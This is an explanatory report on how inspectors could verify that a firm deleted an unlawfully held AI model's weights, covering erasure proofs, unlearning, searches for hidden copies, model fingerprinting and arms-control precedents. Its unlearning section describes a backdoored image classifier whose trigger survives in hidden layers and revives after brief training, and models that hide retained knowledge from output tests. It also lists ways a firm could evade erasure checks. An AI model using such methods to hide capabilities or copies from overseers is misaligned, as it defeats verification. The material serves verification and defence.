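The verifier still had to send as much data as the device could hold. *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) describes a method in which the verifier sends only a short random number. The device uses this number to calculate an equally short answer. The calculation needs almost all of the device's memory, so a device that keeps even a modest part of its old data has only a negligible chance of finishing correctly.

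The calculation produces many intermediate values, each a hash of certain earlier ones. The proof treats this as a game with pebbles. A pebble on a value means the device has that value in memory. The player may put a pebble on a value only when all the values it depends on have pebbles, and may pick pebbles up to use elsewhere. The dependencies are arranged so that a player with too few pebbles keeps having to pick up ones that are needed again later. The number of pebbles corresponds to the amount of available memory, so a device that has reserved space for M-1 has too few.

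The weakness is speed. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports that the work grows with the square of the memory size, so ten times as much memory takes a hundred times as long. A later design is much faster but can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

### What the proof takes for granted

All of these protocols assume that the verifier knows how much memory the device has. If the inspectors believe that a server has 15 TB of storage and it has 16 TB, the firm can fill 15 TB with random data and keep M-1 on the rest. Perito and Tsudik also assume that the attacker has only altered software, and note that checks of this kind are in general impossible against someone who can modify the hardware. That assumption was fair for a virus on a sensor, but the firm owns its servers and employs people who can open them. The inspectors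 therefore have to open the servers too, and count the drives and memory chips.

The test also works only if the device has no outside help. Otherwise, with the original protocol, it could send the random data to another machine and fetch it back when asked. With the short challenge, it could forward the question to a machine with more memory. Perito and Tsudik required radio silence during the test and suggested jamming the sensor's radio to enforce it.

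*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this condition, requiring only that outside help be slow to arrive. The verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces of the stored data and times each reply. A device that has the data in memory can answer at once, while one that has to ask a distant helper or recompute the missing piece answers too late. However, the proof no longer covers the whole memory. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, passing 71 timed rounds proves that a device with 8 KB of memory has erased 90% of it, and a cheating device has at most one chance in a thousand of passing.

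Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols for proving erasure on three small devices. All were feasible, though the slower devices needed several seconds, and none was best in every setting. The researchers also point out that these proofs aren't designed to prevent laboratory recovery. A drive that has passed could still hold readable traces in its hidden areas, so the inspectors should also purge it before returning it to the firm.

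### Tests on AI hardware

The company Amodo Design has tried the method on AI servers, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. Its engineers adapted the protocol of Bursuc and colleagues and first tested it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. They wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached drive. They then ran tests with Nvidia's H200 chips and estimated that wiping the working memory of one tray of a newer system, the GB200, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 TB of disk storage as well could take more than 24 hours.

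The test is secure only if recomputing a missing value takes longer than the time allowed for a reply, which the engineers took to be one millisecond. The server's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so they built the web of values to make recomputing any missing value take at least 65,536. This margin is fairly thin, because a nearby machine 1.7 times as fast could recompute a value in time.

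Light also travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a helper storing the data up to 100 km away could in principle answer within that time. The inspectors should set a much shorter limit or cut the cables. If the servers have to stay connected, the inspectors could monitor the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping all of a cluster's cables and adding a gateway that removes hidden signals, but the cost of a demonstration device was still being estimated.

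The drive in the test was slow because drives like it write quickly only to a small part of their storage. It was advertised at 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GB and averaged about 160 MB per second over a full terabyte.

The engineers also found that they had to wipe everything at once. If the inspectors test one disk at a time, the firm can move M-1 to a disk they have already tested. It can also move M-1 between servers that can communicate with one another, and even network switches have some memory.

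A may not need proofs of erasure for a single deletion order. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the firm could switch off every server at the same time and the inspectors could melt the drives. Proofs of erasure make more sense where the drives are too expensive to destroy, where B won't let foreign inspectors take hardware apart, or where a treaty requires regular checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* addresses the last case and lists memory wiping and physical monitoring among the defences against secret use of AI chips.

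### The arithmetic for a data centre

Suppose the firm's data centre has 10 petabytes (PB) of storage, or 10,000 TB, and the inspectors can fill it at 100 GB per second.

10,000,000 GB ÷ 100 GB per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The speed is plausible, since about 670 drives of 15 TB each would hold 10 PB and together could write roughly 110 GB per second at the speed Amodo measured. The whole data centre would be out of service for more than a day, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

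The storage that the proof does not cover is a bigger problem. If the proof leaves out 1% of the storage, those 100 TB could hold 100 copies of M-1 or 400 compressed copies.

| Share of 10 PB left unproved | Amount | Copies of M-1 (1 TB) | Compressed copies (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 TB | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 100 TB | 100 | 400 |
| 0.01% | 1 TB | 1 | 4 |
| 0.002% | 0.2 TB | 0 | 0 |

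Inspectors need to account for more than 99.9975% of the storage before the remainder is too small to hold a compressed copy, so a percentage that would be excellent for removing a virus is not enough here. Amodo's engineers can't overwrite the software that runs the wipe, but they hope to keep the unwiped part below 1 GB in total. If each of 670 servers had a gap of that size, the firm would have 670 GB, enough for two compressed copies spread across the machines.

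Checking the storage by random sampling is quick compared with filling it. A single copy of M-1 takes up 0.01% of 10 PB, and by Perito and Tsudik's formula, about 46,000 random checks would have a 99% chance of hitting the space it occupies. At a millisecond each, those checks would take 46 seconds. A compressed copy would require about 184,000 checks, or three minutes.

The firm also has lawful data in the same building, including L and customer records. It will want to copy this data elsewhere before the wipe and restore it afterwards. Somebody has to inspect what leaves, because the firm could hide M-1 among the copied files. A method in Perito and Tsudik's paper would speed up the restoration. The verifier can fill the memory with an encrypted version of approved data, which looks random to the device, and release the key once the device has passed the test. But the inspectors, or a neutral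 party, would first have to hold the firm's lawful data and be satisfied that M-1 was not hidden in it.

### Weights that never leave the chip in readable form

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside, a process called attestation. A model's owner could send out encrypted weights and release the key to an enclave only after attestation shows that it is running an approved program. Destroying the key when the licence ends would make the weights useless.

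This works only if the weights never left the enclave in readable form. The firm has already had readable weights on its own machines, so putting M-1 into an enclave now and destroying the key would prove nothing about earlier copies. A and B could use enclaves for future licensed models, but not to repair this breach.

Even for new models, the protection has gaps. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's version encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip, but leaves the weights unencrypted in the AI chip's memory because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. The chip controls which programs may read that memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the same technology, describes how the chip erases memory that a program has finished with. A dedicated security processor checks a signed command and writes zeros over the memory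 in chunks. A remote inspector can't watch this, so they have to trust Nvidia's design.

Rival states may not be willing to do that, because whichever state's companies make the chips, the other has reason to suspect a back door. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for checking AI agreements, argues that states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The draft therefore recommends physical monitoring and cross-checks between devices that each side trusts separately.

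An enclave also does nothing about distillation, because customers still receive readable answers.

### Quantum certificates of deletion

Quantum physics allows a kind of proof of deletion that ordinary computing does not. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) studied provable deletion for data held by a remote host, and in 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam proposed a form of encryption with "certified deletion". These schemes rely on the impossibility of perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, and on the fact that measuring one generally changes it. A recipient can prove deletion by measuring the encoded message in a way that destroys the information needed to read it.

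M-1 is an ordinary file, and the firm may already have copied it. If the firm now encoded it in quantum form and produced a valid deletion certificate, the certificate would cover only the quantum version. Delivering M in quantum form from the start would not have helped much either, since the firm would have had to convert it to ordinary numbers to run it on ordinary chips.

### When the order allows unlearning

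An order might let the firm keep M-3 if it removes what the model learned from M's outputs. The inspectors would then have to confirm that removal in a file that still exists.

Comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning is not enough to confirm that data was removed. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) cite earlier research showing that a developer can arrive at the same weights with or without a given piece of data. They instead require a cryptographic proof of how the developer produced the model. The developer first proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that the deleted item is no longer in the dataset. Each proof is linked to the previous ones so the developer can't secretly put the record back later.

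The researchers tested this on simple statistical models and small neural networks, all far smaller than M-3. The proofs also have to begin with the original training, and the firm trained M-3 without them. It would have to retrain the model with proofs, and it could then leave out M's text. A dishonest firm could also put a deleted item back under a new identity, a problem that Eisenhofer and colleagues leave open. For M-3, that could mean rewording M's answers and adding them as new text.

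*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses an enclave instead of a purely cryptographic proof. The developer divides the training data into separate parts and trains a small model on each. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the models that the item affected, and the enclave attests to the retraining. In earlier research, this kind of retraining was about 2.5 to 4.6 times faster than starting from scratch. The method would have suited M-3 if the firm had divided its data into 20 parts and kept all of M's text in one of them. If the text were spread across all 20, the firm would have to retrain every model.

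Weng and colleagues also point out that a company could easily cheat by running the unlearning procedure on a second copy of its model and continuing to serve customers with the original. Their system therefore also checks that the answers customers receive come from the corrected model, but it can't check what the company does with the original in private.

An easier approach would be to question the model to see whether it still has the forbidden knowledge. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no test of this kind can show that the data is gone from a network trained by gradient descent, the method behind practically all large models. For any model that passes, they can construct another that gives exactly the same outputs but still contains everything the original network had learned. The second model keeps the old features in a hidden layer,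 connected to the output by weights of zero.

They also showed that something similar can happen in practice. They trained an image classifier with a backdoor, a small pattern that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer. Knowing only 10% of the poisoned training images, they edited one layer of the network, which cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Retraining without those known images left it at 76% to 100%, because the other poisoned images were still in the data. The edited model still stored the backdoor in earlier layers, and one to ten further training steps brought it back, even though its outputs had looked much better than the retrained model's.

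Output tests can still show that unlearning has failed. If M-3 still finds flaws in power station software as well as it did before, A needs no further evidence. If it stops finding them, the inspectors should ask for the weights and train the model briefly on a few examples of the skill. In the backdoor experiment, a single training step on 128 images, 8 of them poisoned, revived the attack, while the attack's success rate stayed near zero in a clean model given the same step. A skill that returns much faster than it appears in a comparable clean model was probably hidden rather than removed. A slow return would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the firm could have hidden the skill in a way that this training doesn't uncover.

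Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend comparing the model's internal layers with those of several models retrained without the data. For M-3, this would mean paying for several full training runs. They also built models from which they could delete data exactly, and deletion matched full retraining in all 2,400 tests. But when the guarantee covered every weight, the model classified only 49% of pictures correctly on a standard ten-category test. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a large language model.

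An order should therefore allow unlearning only when A could tolerate some of M's influence remaining. If M-3 has a dangerous ability that came from M, retraining from a checked dataset is much safer.

### Copies somewhere else

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each erased drive, listing its serial number, the erasure method and the name of the person who checked the erasure. They add that if an organisation loses track of its drives earlier, these certificates show only that it erased those particular drives, not every drive that held the data.

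Stronger methods don't remove this limit. A proof of secure erasure covers only the memory the inspectors tested, when they tested it, and a proof of unlearning covers only one model. The firm could copy M-1 to a 1 TB drive on Monday, send it home with an engineer, and pass a perfect test of all 10 PB on Tuesday.

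## Looking for copies that nobody declared

The firm has given the inspectors a list of every copy it says it has, and they have watched it erase each one. They can check that the list is accurate by going to each drive on it, but an undeclared copy could be on any other drive, including one they have never heard of. No single observation could rule that out, although finding one hidden copy would prove the declaration false. A therefore has to judge how much confidence a series of unsuccessful searches deserves.

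### Why the copies are hard to count

Training and deploying a model produces so many copies of its weights that even an honest firm could easily lose count. Suppose the firm fine-tuned M for ten days and saved a checkpoint every six hours, which makes 40 checkpoints. If its storage system keeps each file in three places in case a disk fails, there are 120 files. During the run, 16 groups of machines may each have had a full set of weights in memory. Afterwards the firm would have copied the finished model to every group of servers that answers customers, and engineers would have made more copies for testing and compression.

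Files also move quickly. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, can send 1 TB in about 13 minutes. The firm had M-1 for two years before the judgment, and cameras that the inspectors install now can't show what left the building during that time.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem". The paper is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

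Barnett notes that weights are easy to copy and that training creates many copies. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof training logs would not be enough, because someone might extract the weights by measuring physical side effects of the hardware. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. A state might therefore be unable to convince others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

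Barnett would monitor inference (running a trained model) instead of relying on deletion. Inspectors would watch the developer's chips for signs that someone was using the model, and would keep watching for weights leaving the premises. Barnett concedes that this may fail too, since the weights may have left before the monitoring began. Monitoring would also have to cover small groups of chips, because a few are enough to run a leading model that may take 10,000 or 100,000 to train. Barnett concludes that it would be far cheaper never to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That does not help A, because M-1 already exists.

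The argument is about models so dangerous that one surviving copy could lead to disaster, and Barnett accepts that the proposed measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much lower assurance. If A's complaint is about lost licence fees, a hidden copy costs A nothing until somebody sells access to it, and it is hard to win many customers in secret. But if M-1 can find flaws in power station software, A has to worry about a hidden copy even if nobody is selling access to it.

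### Whether the problem is equally hard for everyone

B's own government is in the best position to find undeclared copies. Its police can arrive without warning, seize equipment, question staff under oath and demand records from the firm's suppliers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of research on verifying AI agreements notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law, so some methods designed for checking states would be excessive for them. After a determined investigation, B could be fairly confident that the firm had no copies left, though an engineer who quit a year ago might still have one.

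B can't simply pass that confidence on to A, because A would have to trust that B searched properly and reported what it found, and B may prefer that its industry keep M-1. A's inspectors therefore need to take part in the search.

If a firm cooperates, the main dangers are forgotten backups and copies that employees made for themselves. Better recordkeeping and an amnesty for staff who hand in copies would deal with much of this. Barnett's argument gives less reason to expect that copies will survive in this case, but the firm still can't prove that it is being honest.

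Barnett seems to be entirely right about hostile states. B could tell the staff what to say, supply false records and keep a copy on a military base closed to foreigners. No current inspection method could rule that out.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sound more hopeful, although they also assume a well-resourced state that wants to cheat. They think it is probably feasible to verify many kinds of AI agreement. Their most promising idea for tracking every copy of a model is to keep the weights inside a few closely monitored data centres from the start, with security strong enough to stop the host country's own insiders. They estimate this would take one to five years to develop. A and B could use it for future models, but not for M-1, which has already spent two years on ordinary machines.

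An honest firm and a dishonest one can both present a tidy list and a set of empty drives, so A can't see directly which kind of opponent it has. A can learn more from how B and the firm respond to awkward requests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

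### Reconstructing the copies from records

Inspectors do best to start with a ledger of every copy that ever existed. Training records show which machines loaded the weights and when the firm saved each checkpoint. Storage records show when someone created, copied or deleted a file, and network records show how much data moved between machines or left the building. For each copy in the ledger, the inspectors need either a record of its deletion or a file they can see.

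Suppose the training records show 40 checkpoints, the firm declares 31, and the storage records show that it had already deleted six others, which leaves three unaccounted for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a crash while a file was being saved, but the inspectors can now ask what happened to those three and know which machines to examine first.

Network records are of limited help in finding undeclared copies. If the data centre normally sends out 500 TB a day, one copy of M-1 adds 0.2% to a day's traffic and a compressed copy adds 0.05%. If the traffic is encrypted, the records show its size and destination but not its contents. They would not show a copy carried out of the building on a drive.

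The other weakness is that the firm wrote most of the records itself. It would have more difficulty altering records held by its cloud provider, internet provider and backup service, so A should request those too. A should do this early, preferably in the first interim order, because companies routinely delete old logs to save space.

### Asking the people who were there

Some of the firm's staff will know things that aren't in the logs. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and think states could set them up in under a year, since neither needs new technology. They recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. For whistleblowers, they suggest protections such as asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. The offer of asylum should also cover relatives, since it would be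 of little use to an engineer whose family has to stay in B.

The inspectors should question the engineers who trained M-1 separately from those who ran the storage, then compare both accounts with the ledger. Former employees and contractors are as important to question as current staff. A good tip can narrow the search from a whole country to one room.

Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblowing and interviews work. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 10% chance of reporting it within a year, whatever the others do.

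| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

A firm that secretly kept using M-1 in its products would run a high risk of exposure, because dozens of people would have to know. A manager who kept a copy on a drive at home would run very little risk. The table also overstates the chance of exposure for large groups, because a credible threat from B's government would frighten all 30 people at once.

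A's intelligence agencies can also look for copies, and they don't need B's permission. But Baker and colleagues note that an intelligence agency's claims are harder for third parties to verify. A may know where a copy is but be unwilling to tell the tribunal how it found out.

### Inspecting data centres

Suppose the firm has 1,000 storage systems, and the inspectors have time to examine 300 of them, chosen at random. If there is a hidden copy on only one system, they have a 30% chance of finding it. If there are copies on five systems, the chance of missing all five is

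700/1,000 × 699/999 × 698/998 × 697/997 × 696/996 ≈ 17%

so the inspectors have about an 83% chance of finding at least one. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a firm that has kept M-1 in everyday use, with copies in many places, and badly against one that has kept a single copy in reserve. To have a 95% chance of finding a single copy, the inspectors would have to examine 950 systems.

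These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise M-1 when they see it. They may not, because a hash identifies only an exact copy and an encrypted file looks like random data. If they recognise M-1 only 80% of the time, their chance of finding a single copy falls from 30% to 24%, and of finding at least one of five from 83% to about 75%. They can improve these odds by asking the firm to decrypt or explain every large file that they can't identify.

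A more basic assumption is that there are only 1,000 systems. Inspectors can compare the firm's list with purchase records, electricity bills and what they see in the building, but the sample cannot reveal a rented server abroad. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to detect secret data centres, because very few companies make advanced chips. That would help find places where someone could run M-1, but not stored copies, since nobody tracks ordinary hard drives and millions of them are large enough to hold one.

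Military sites are a separate problem. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power supplies and purchasing records could partly make up for a lack of access, but these reveal chips and buildings, not files. There is some precedent for access, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their mutual distrust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from a group at the Oxford Martin School, outlines workable ways to verify AI agreements in general, but forecasts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI in areas such as weapons. If B's army had put a compressed version of M-1 into its own equipment, A would have little chance of being allowed to look for it.

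### Monitoring what the chips run

Someone who wants to use a hidden copy has to run it on chips, and inspectors can monitor some of those. *If you can't trust then verify*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to audit a sample of the work. A data centre would keep a list of everything it produces, with a hash for each output. Thousands of times a day, the verifier would pick an output, and the operator would send the input, the weights and anything else needed to reproduce it to a secure room inside the data centre, where computers would repeat the calculation. If the firm had used M-1 but listed the output as the work of a lawful model, the repeat would probably give a different result.

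Auditing the listed work doesn't rule out unlisted work, so inspectors also have to show that the chips had no capacity left for any. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours. M-1 needs at least eight of these chips to hold its weights, so running one copy on eight chips all month would take 8 × 720 = 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the total. Inspectors who had accounted for 99.9% of the chip-hours could still have missed it.

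Most of the research is about much larger activities. Baker and colleagues consider how to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, the scale of training a leading model or running a service for millions of people. They think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods: features built into chips, devices attached to the cables, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The first three still need substantial research before they could resist a determined cheat. Even if all six worked as intended, a team using eight chips to look for flaws in power station software would be far below the scale the methods were designed for.

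Another idea is to block chips from running M-1. Scher and Thiergart think such restrictions would have to cover nearly all the world's AI chips. They consider this perhaps feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. M-1 falls between the two, and a compressed copy of 250 GB would fit on two H200s. A should therefore expect chip monitoring to prevent the firm from using M-1 on a commercial scale, but to be much less effective against a small group.

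### Recognising M-1 in a public service

A hidden copy may reappear as a paid service under another name. Inspectors could test for this by fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its own characteristics. A fingerprint differs from a watermark, which a developer usually adds on purpose. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box methods, which use a model's weights or internal activity, from black-box methods, which use only its answers.

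White-box methods would help inspectors who have found a suspicious file. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by the internal patterns associated with refusing a request. These patterns stayed very similar after fine-tuning, merging and compression, but attacks that break a model's safety training could disrupt them. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several white-box methods designed for text models were much less able to identify models that also handle other data, such as images. If the firm had added image recognition to M-1, the inspectors would need a different test.

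The operator of an undeclared service would not hand over its weights, so inspectors would have to rely on black-box methods. *Stemma* (2026) describes one that finds the boundaries where a change in the question changes a model's answer. Derived models often inherit these boundaries, while separately trained models are less likely to share them. The method distinguished related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods across several kinds of modification.

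Simpler clues can mislead. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a prompt reveals which family its model belongs to. The method worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it. On new examples, it gave a usable measurement in only half the cases, and it recognised only half of the related pairs in those cases. The paper recommends reporting "could not tell" separately from "looks different". A search for undeclared copies should follow the same rule, because otherwise services that nobody could test properly will look innocent.

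The test can also produce false alarms. Suppose the inspectors test 10,000 services, one of which runs M-1, and the test wrongly flags 1% of the others. They will have about 100 false alarms and at most one real match, so a match is only a reason to investigate further. Some matches will also be lawful, because A's customers have licences to run M. The inspectors therefore have to look for features that M-1 has and M does not, and they should record these before the firm deletes M-1.

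Fingerprinting also works only if inspectors can query a service that runs the model, so it won't detect a copy of M-1 that is in storage or that only an intelligence agency uses.

### South Africa, Iraq and Syria

Arms inspectors have dealt with the same problem with physical weapons. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them in secret before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and admitted this only in March 1993. After the Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its banned weapons and destroy them under UN supervision, but it secretly destroyed many of them in the summer of 1991. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then had to verify.

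| | South Africa | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Listed its nuclear material in 1991 but did not disclose the weapons until 1993 | Incomplete, and revised repeatedly | Still not accurate and complete in May 2026 |
| Access | Very broad, including former weapons sites | Repeatedly obstructed | Much better after the government fell in December 2024 |
| Records | Detailed production logs, though officials had destroyed the weapon designs | Many hidden or destroyed | Tens of thousands of pages handed over by the new government |
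| Remaining doubt | Small: inspectors found no sign that anything was missing | Large until after the 2003 invasion | Large: many suspected sites still to visit |

Inspectors did not watch South Africa or Iraq destroy their weapons, but the world came to believe South Africa and not Iraq. South Africa still had the enriched uranium from its weapons and the daily operating records of the plant that made it. The International Atomic Energy Agency could estimate how much the plant should have produced and compare that with what South Africa presented. The estimate had a margin of error, and the agency warned that verifying that an inventory is complete is inherently difficult in a country with a long-running nuclear programme.

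Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence along with the weapons. UN inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, partly by digging up the remains. They had much less success with anthrax, because Iraq could not show how much it had made or poured away. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then revealed a large store of hidden documents. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that this was largely true, but by then suspicion that Iraq still had such weapons had helped to justify a war.

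The firm should not delete M-1 before inspectors arrive, even if it wants to comply, because it would destroy the easiest evidence of its good faith, as Iraq did.

Syria shows that a declared stockpile can be destroyed while an undeclared one survives. According to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have also been destroyed. But OPCW inspectors had identified 26 problems with the declaration and resolved only seven of them by May 2026. For years, they could tell that something was missing but not where it was.

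After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, its successors let inspectors into new sites, arranged access to former weapons experts and, by June 2026, had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, Syria's representative told the Security Council (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria then declared 42 aerial bombs, and the OPCW confirmed in August that it had destroyed them, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). In early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment from the programme.

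In May, the OPCW knew of more than 100 possible sites besides the 26 that Syria had declared, and had visited just over 20. Syria was also investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site after someone reported them to the OPCW. Their disappearance is a good reason for inspectors to seal whatever they find on the day they find it. Even Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration. The OPCW nevertheless restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

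Arms inspectors were helped most by comparing the materials that went in with what came out, but this method doesn't work for weights. Making a bomb uses up uranium or chemicals that someone has to mine, buy or import, while copying M-1 uses up no raw material. If the firm made 120 copies and shows the inspectors 119, they can't detect the missing copy by checking stocks of material. Chemical weapons can also leave physical evidence for years. In August 2025, inspectors in Syria took samples from decayed barrels under the soil and found a warfare agent and its breakdown products. A drive that once held M-1 may contain traces of it, but inspectors need the drive to find them.

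A has a small advantage because a hidden copy of M-1 will lose most of its commercial value once better lawful models are available, whereas a bomb can remain dangerous for decades. The copy may remain dangerous after it loses that value, because power stations replace their software slowly.

### How much a clean search should reassure A

Suppose that, before any search, A thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm has hidden a copy. A search would find a hidden copy 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 have a hidden copy, and the search finds 120 of them and misses 80. The search comes back clean in those 80 cases and in the 800 with no hidden copy, so the chance of a hidden copy after a clean search is 80/880, or about 9%.

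If a second search is as effective as the first and independent of it, it finds 48 of the remaining 80 copies and misses 32. The chance that a copy remains after two clean searches is then 32/832, or about 4%. This figure depends heavily on how suspicious A was to begin with.

| Chance of a hidden copy before searching | After one clean search | After two independent clean searches |
|---|---|---|
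| 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% | 14% |

Both starting figures are matters of judgment. A could base the first on the firm's past honesty and on how much the firm would gain from keeping M-1. A could test the second by having a neutral party hide some harmless files of the same size in the data centre and counting how many the inspectors find. But someone who has had two years to plan may hide M-1 better than the neutral party hid the test files, so the test would probably overstate the inspectors' chance of finding a real copy.

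The 4% figure is the most doubtful because it assumes that the two searches are independent, which is rarely true. If both teams work from the firm's list of 1,000 storage systems, neither will find a copy on an unlisted system. Suppose the first search missed 40% of hidden copies because they were on closed military sites. A second team without access to those sites will miss the same ones, and the chance of a hidden copy stays at 9%, however carefully it works. If the second team found a fifth of what the first one missed, the chance would fall only to about 7%.

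A should therefore vary the methods instead of repeating the best one. An interview with a former employee can reveal an unlisted copy, and a fingerprint test can detect one in use abroad. These methods can still fail together, because a government willing to falsify the firm's records will probably also threaten its staff into silence.

A cannot calculate what chance of a hidden copy it should accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed different numbers in the talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban, and each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate. They never agreed, and the treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

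A can at least estimate the expected loss from a copy that may remain hidden. If a hidden copy would cost A's developer $15 million in future sales, a 4% chance that one exists means an expected loss of $600,000, and a third search isn't worth doing if it costs more than that. If the copy would also create a one-in-ten chance of a blackout costing $10 billion, the same 4% adds an expected loss of $40 million, and A has good reason to keep looking.

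## Staging the order and deciding when it has been met

If the tribunal orders only deletion, B can choose the order of the steps, and the wrong order can make deletion impossible to verify. A firm that erases M-1 before listing its copies may destroy the evidence of its own compliance, as Iraq did. It can also make another copy after completing the list if its servers are still online. The tribunal should order one step at a time and specify the document or test that will show each step is complete.

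The timetable below borrows from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and from an American trade secret case.

| Stage | Who acts | What ends it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | B's authorities seal the storage and cut its network links; the firm stops using the models and keeps all logs | Inspectors report that every known copy is under seal | B must seize the machines |
| Inventory | The firm's officers swear to a list of every copy ever made and what became of it | Inspectors match the list to training, storage and suppliers' records | Inspectors search the machines involved, and later stages wait |
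| Custody | Inspectors encrypt one reference file and a neutral custodian stores it | The hash matches and a trial decryption works | Erasure does not start |
| Erasure | The firm erases while inspectors watch | Inspectors sign a certificate for each drive | Inspectors take the drive and melt it |
| Search | Inspectors, with B's police | Inspectors report that they have finished the agreed searches and explained every lead | More searches; a presumption of breach if B refused access |
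| Monitoring | A monitor whom the tribunal appoints | A fixed period passes with nothing unexplained | The period stops running, and the search resumes |
| Closing | The tribunal | A written decision, after which the custodian destroys its file | The tribunal lists what is still missing and sets a date for it |

An interim order may already have imposed the freeze. B can pay the compensation at any point, since it doesn't depend on the inspectors' work.

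### Relief tied to inspectors' reports

Iran reached its nuclear agreement with six powers and the European Union in July 2015. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, earlier UN sanctions resolutions would end, without another Council vote, as soon as the Council received a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Iran had taken specified steps.

In *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued on 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed the core vessel from its Arak reactor and filled the openings with concrete. Iran had also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg or less, kept no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at its Natanz enrichment plant and taken all nuclear material out of another plant at Fordow. It had listed its centrifuge rotor tubes, and inspectors checked them by counting and numbering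 them. The UN, the EU and the United States lifted or waived their nuclear-related sanctions that day, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*.

A checklist suits a staged order because it leaves little room to argue about whether a stage is complete. In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini called the IAEA's report on Iran "essentially an item-by-item checklist" with few details, which is a fair complaint from anyone who wanted to know how Iran had carried out each item.

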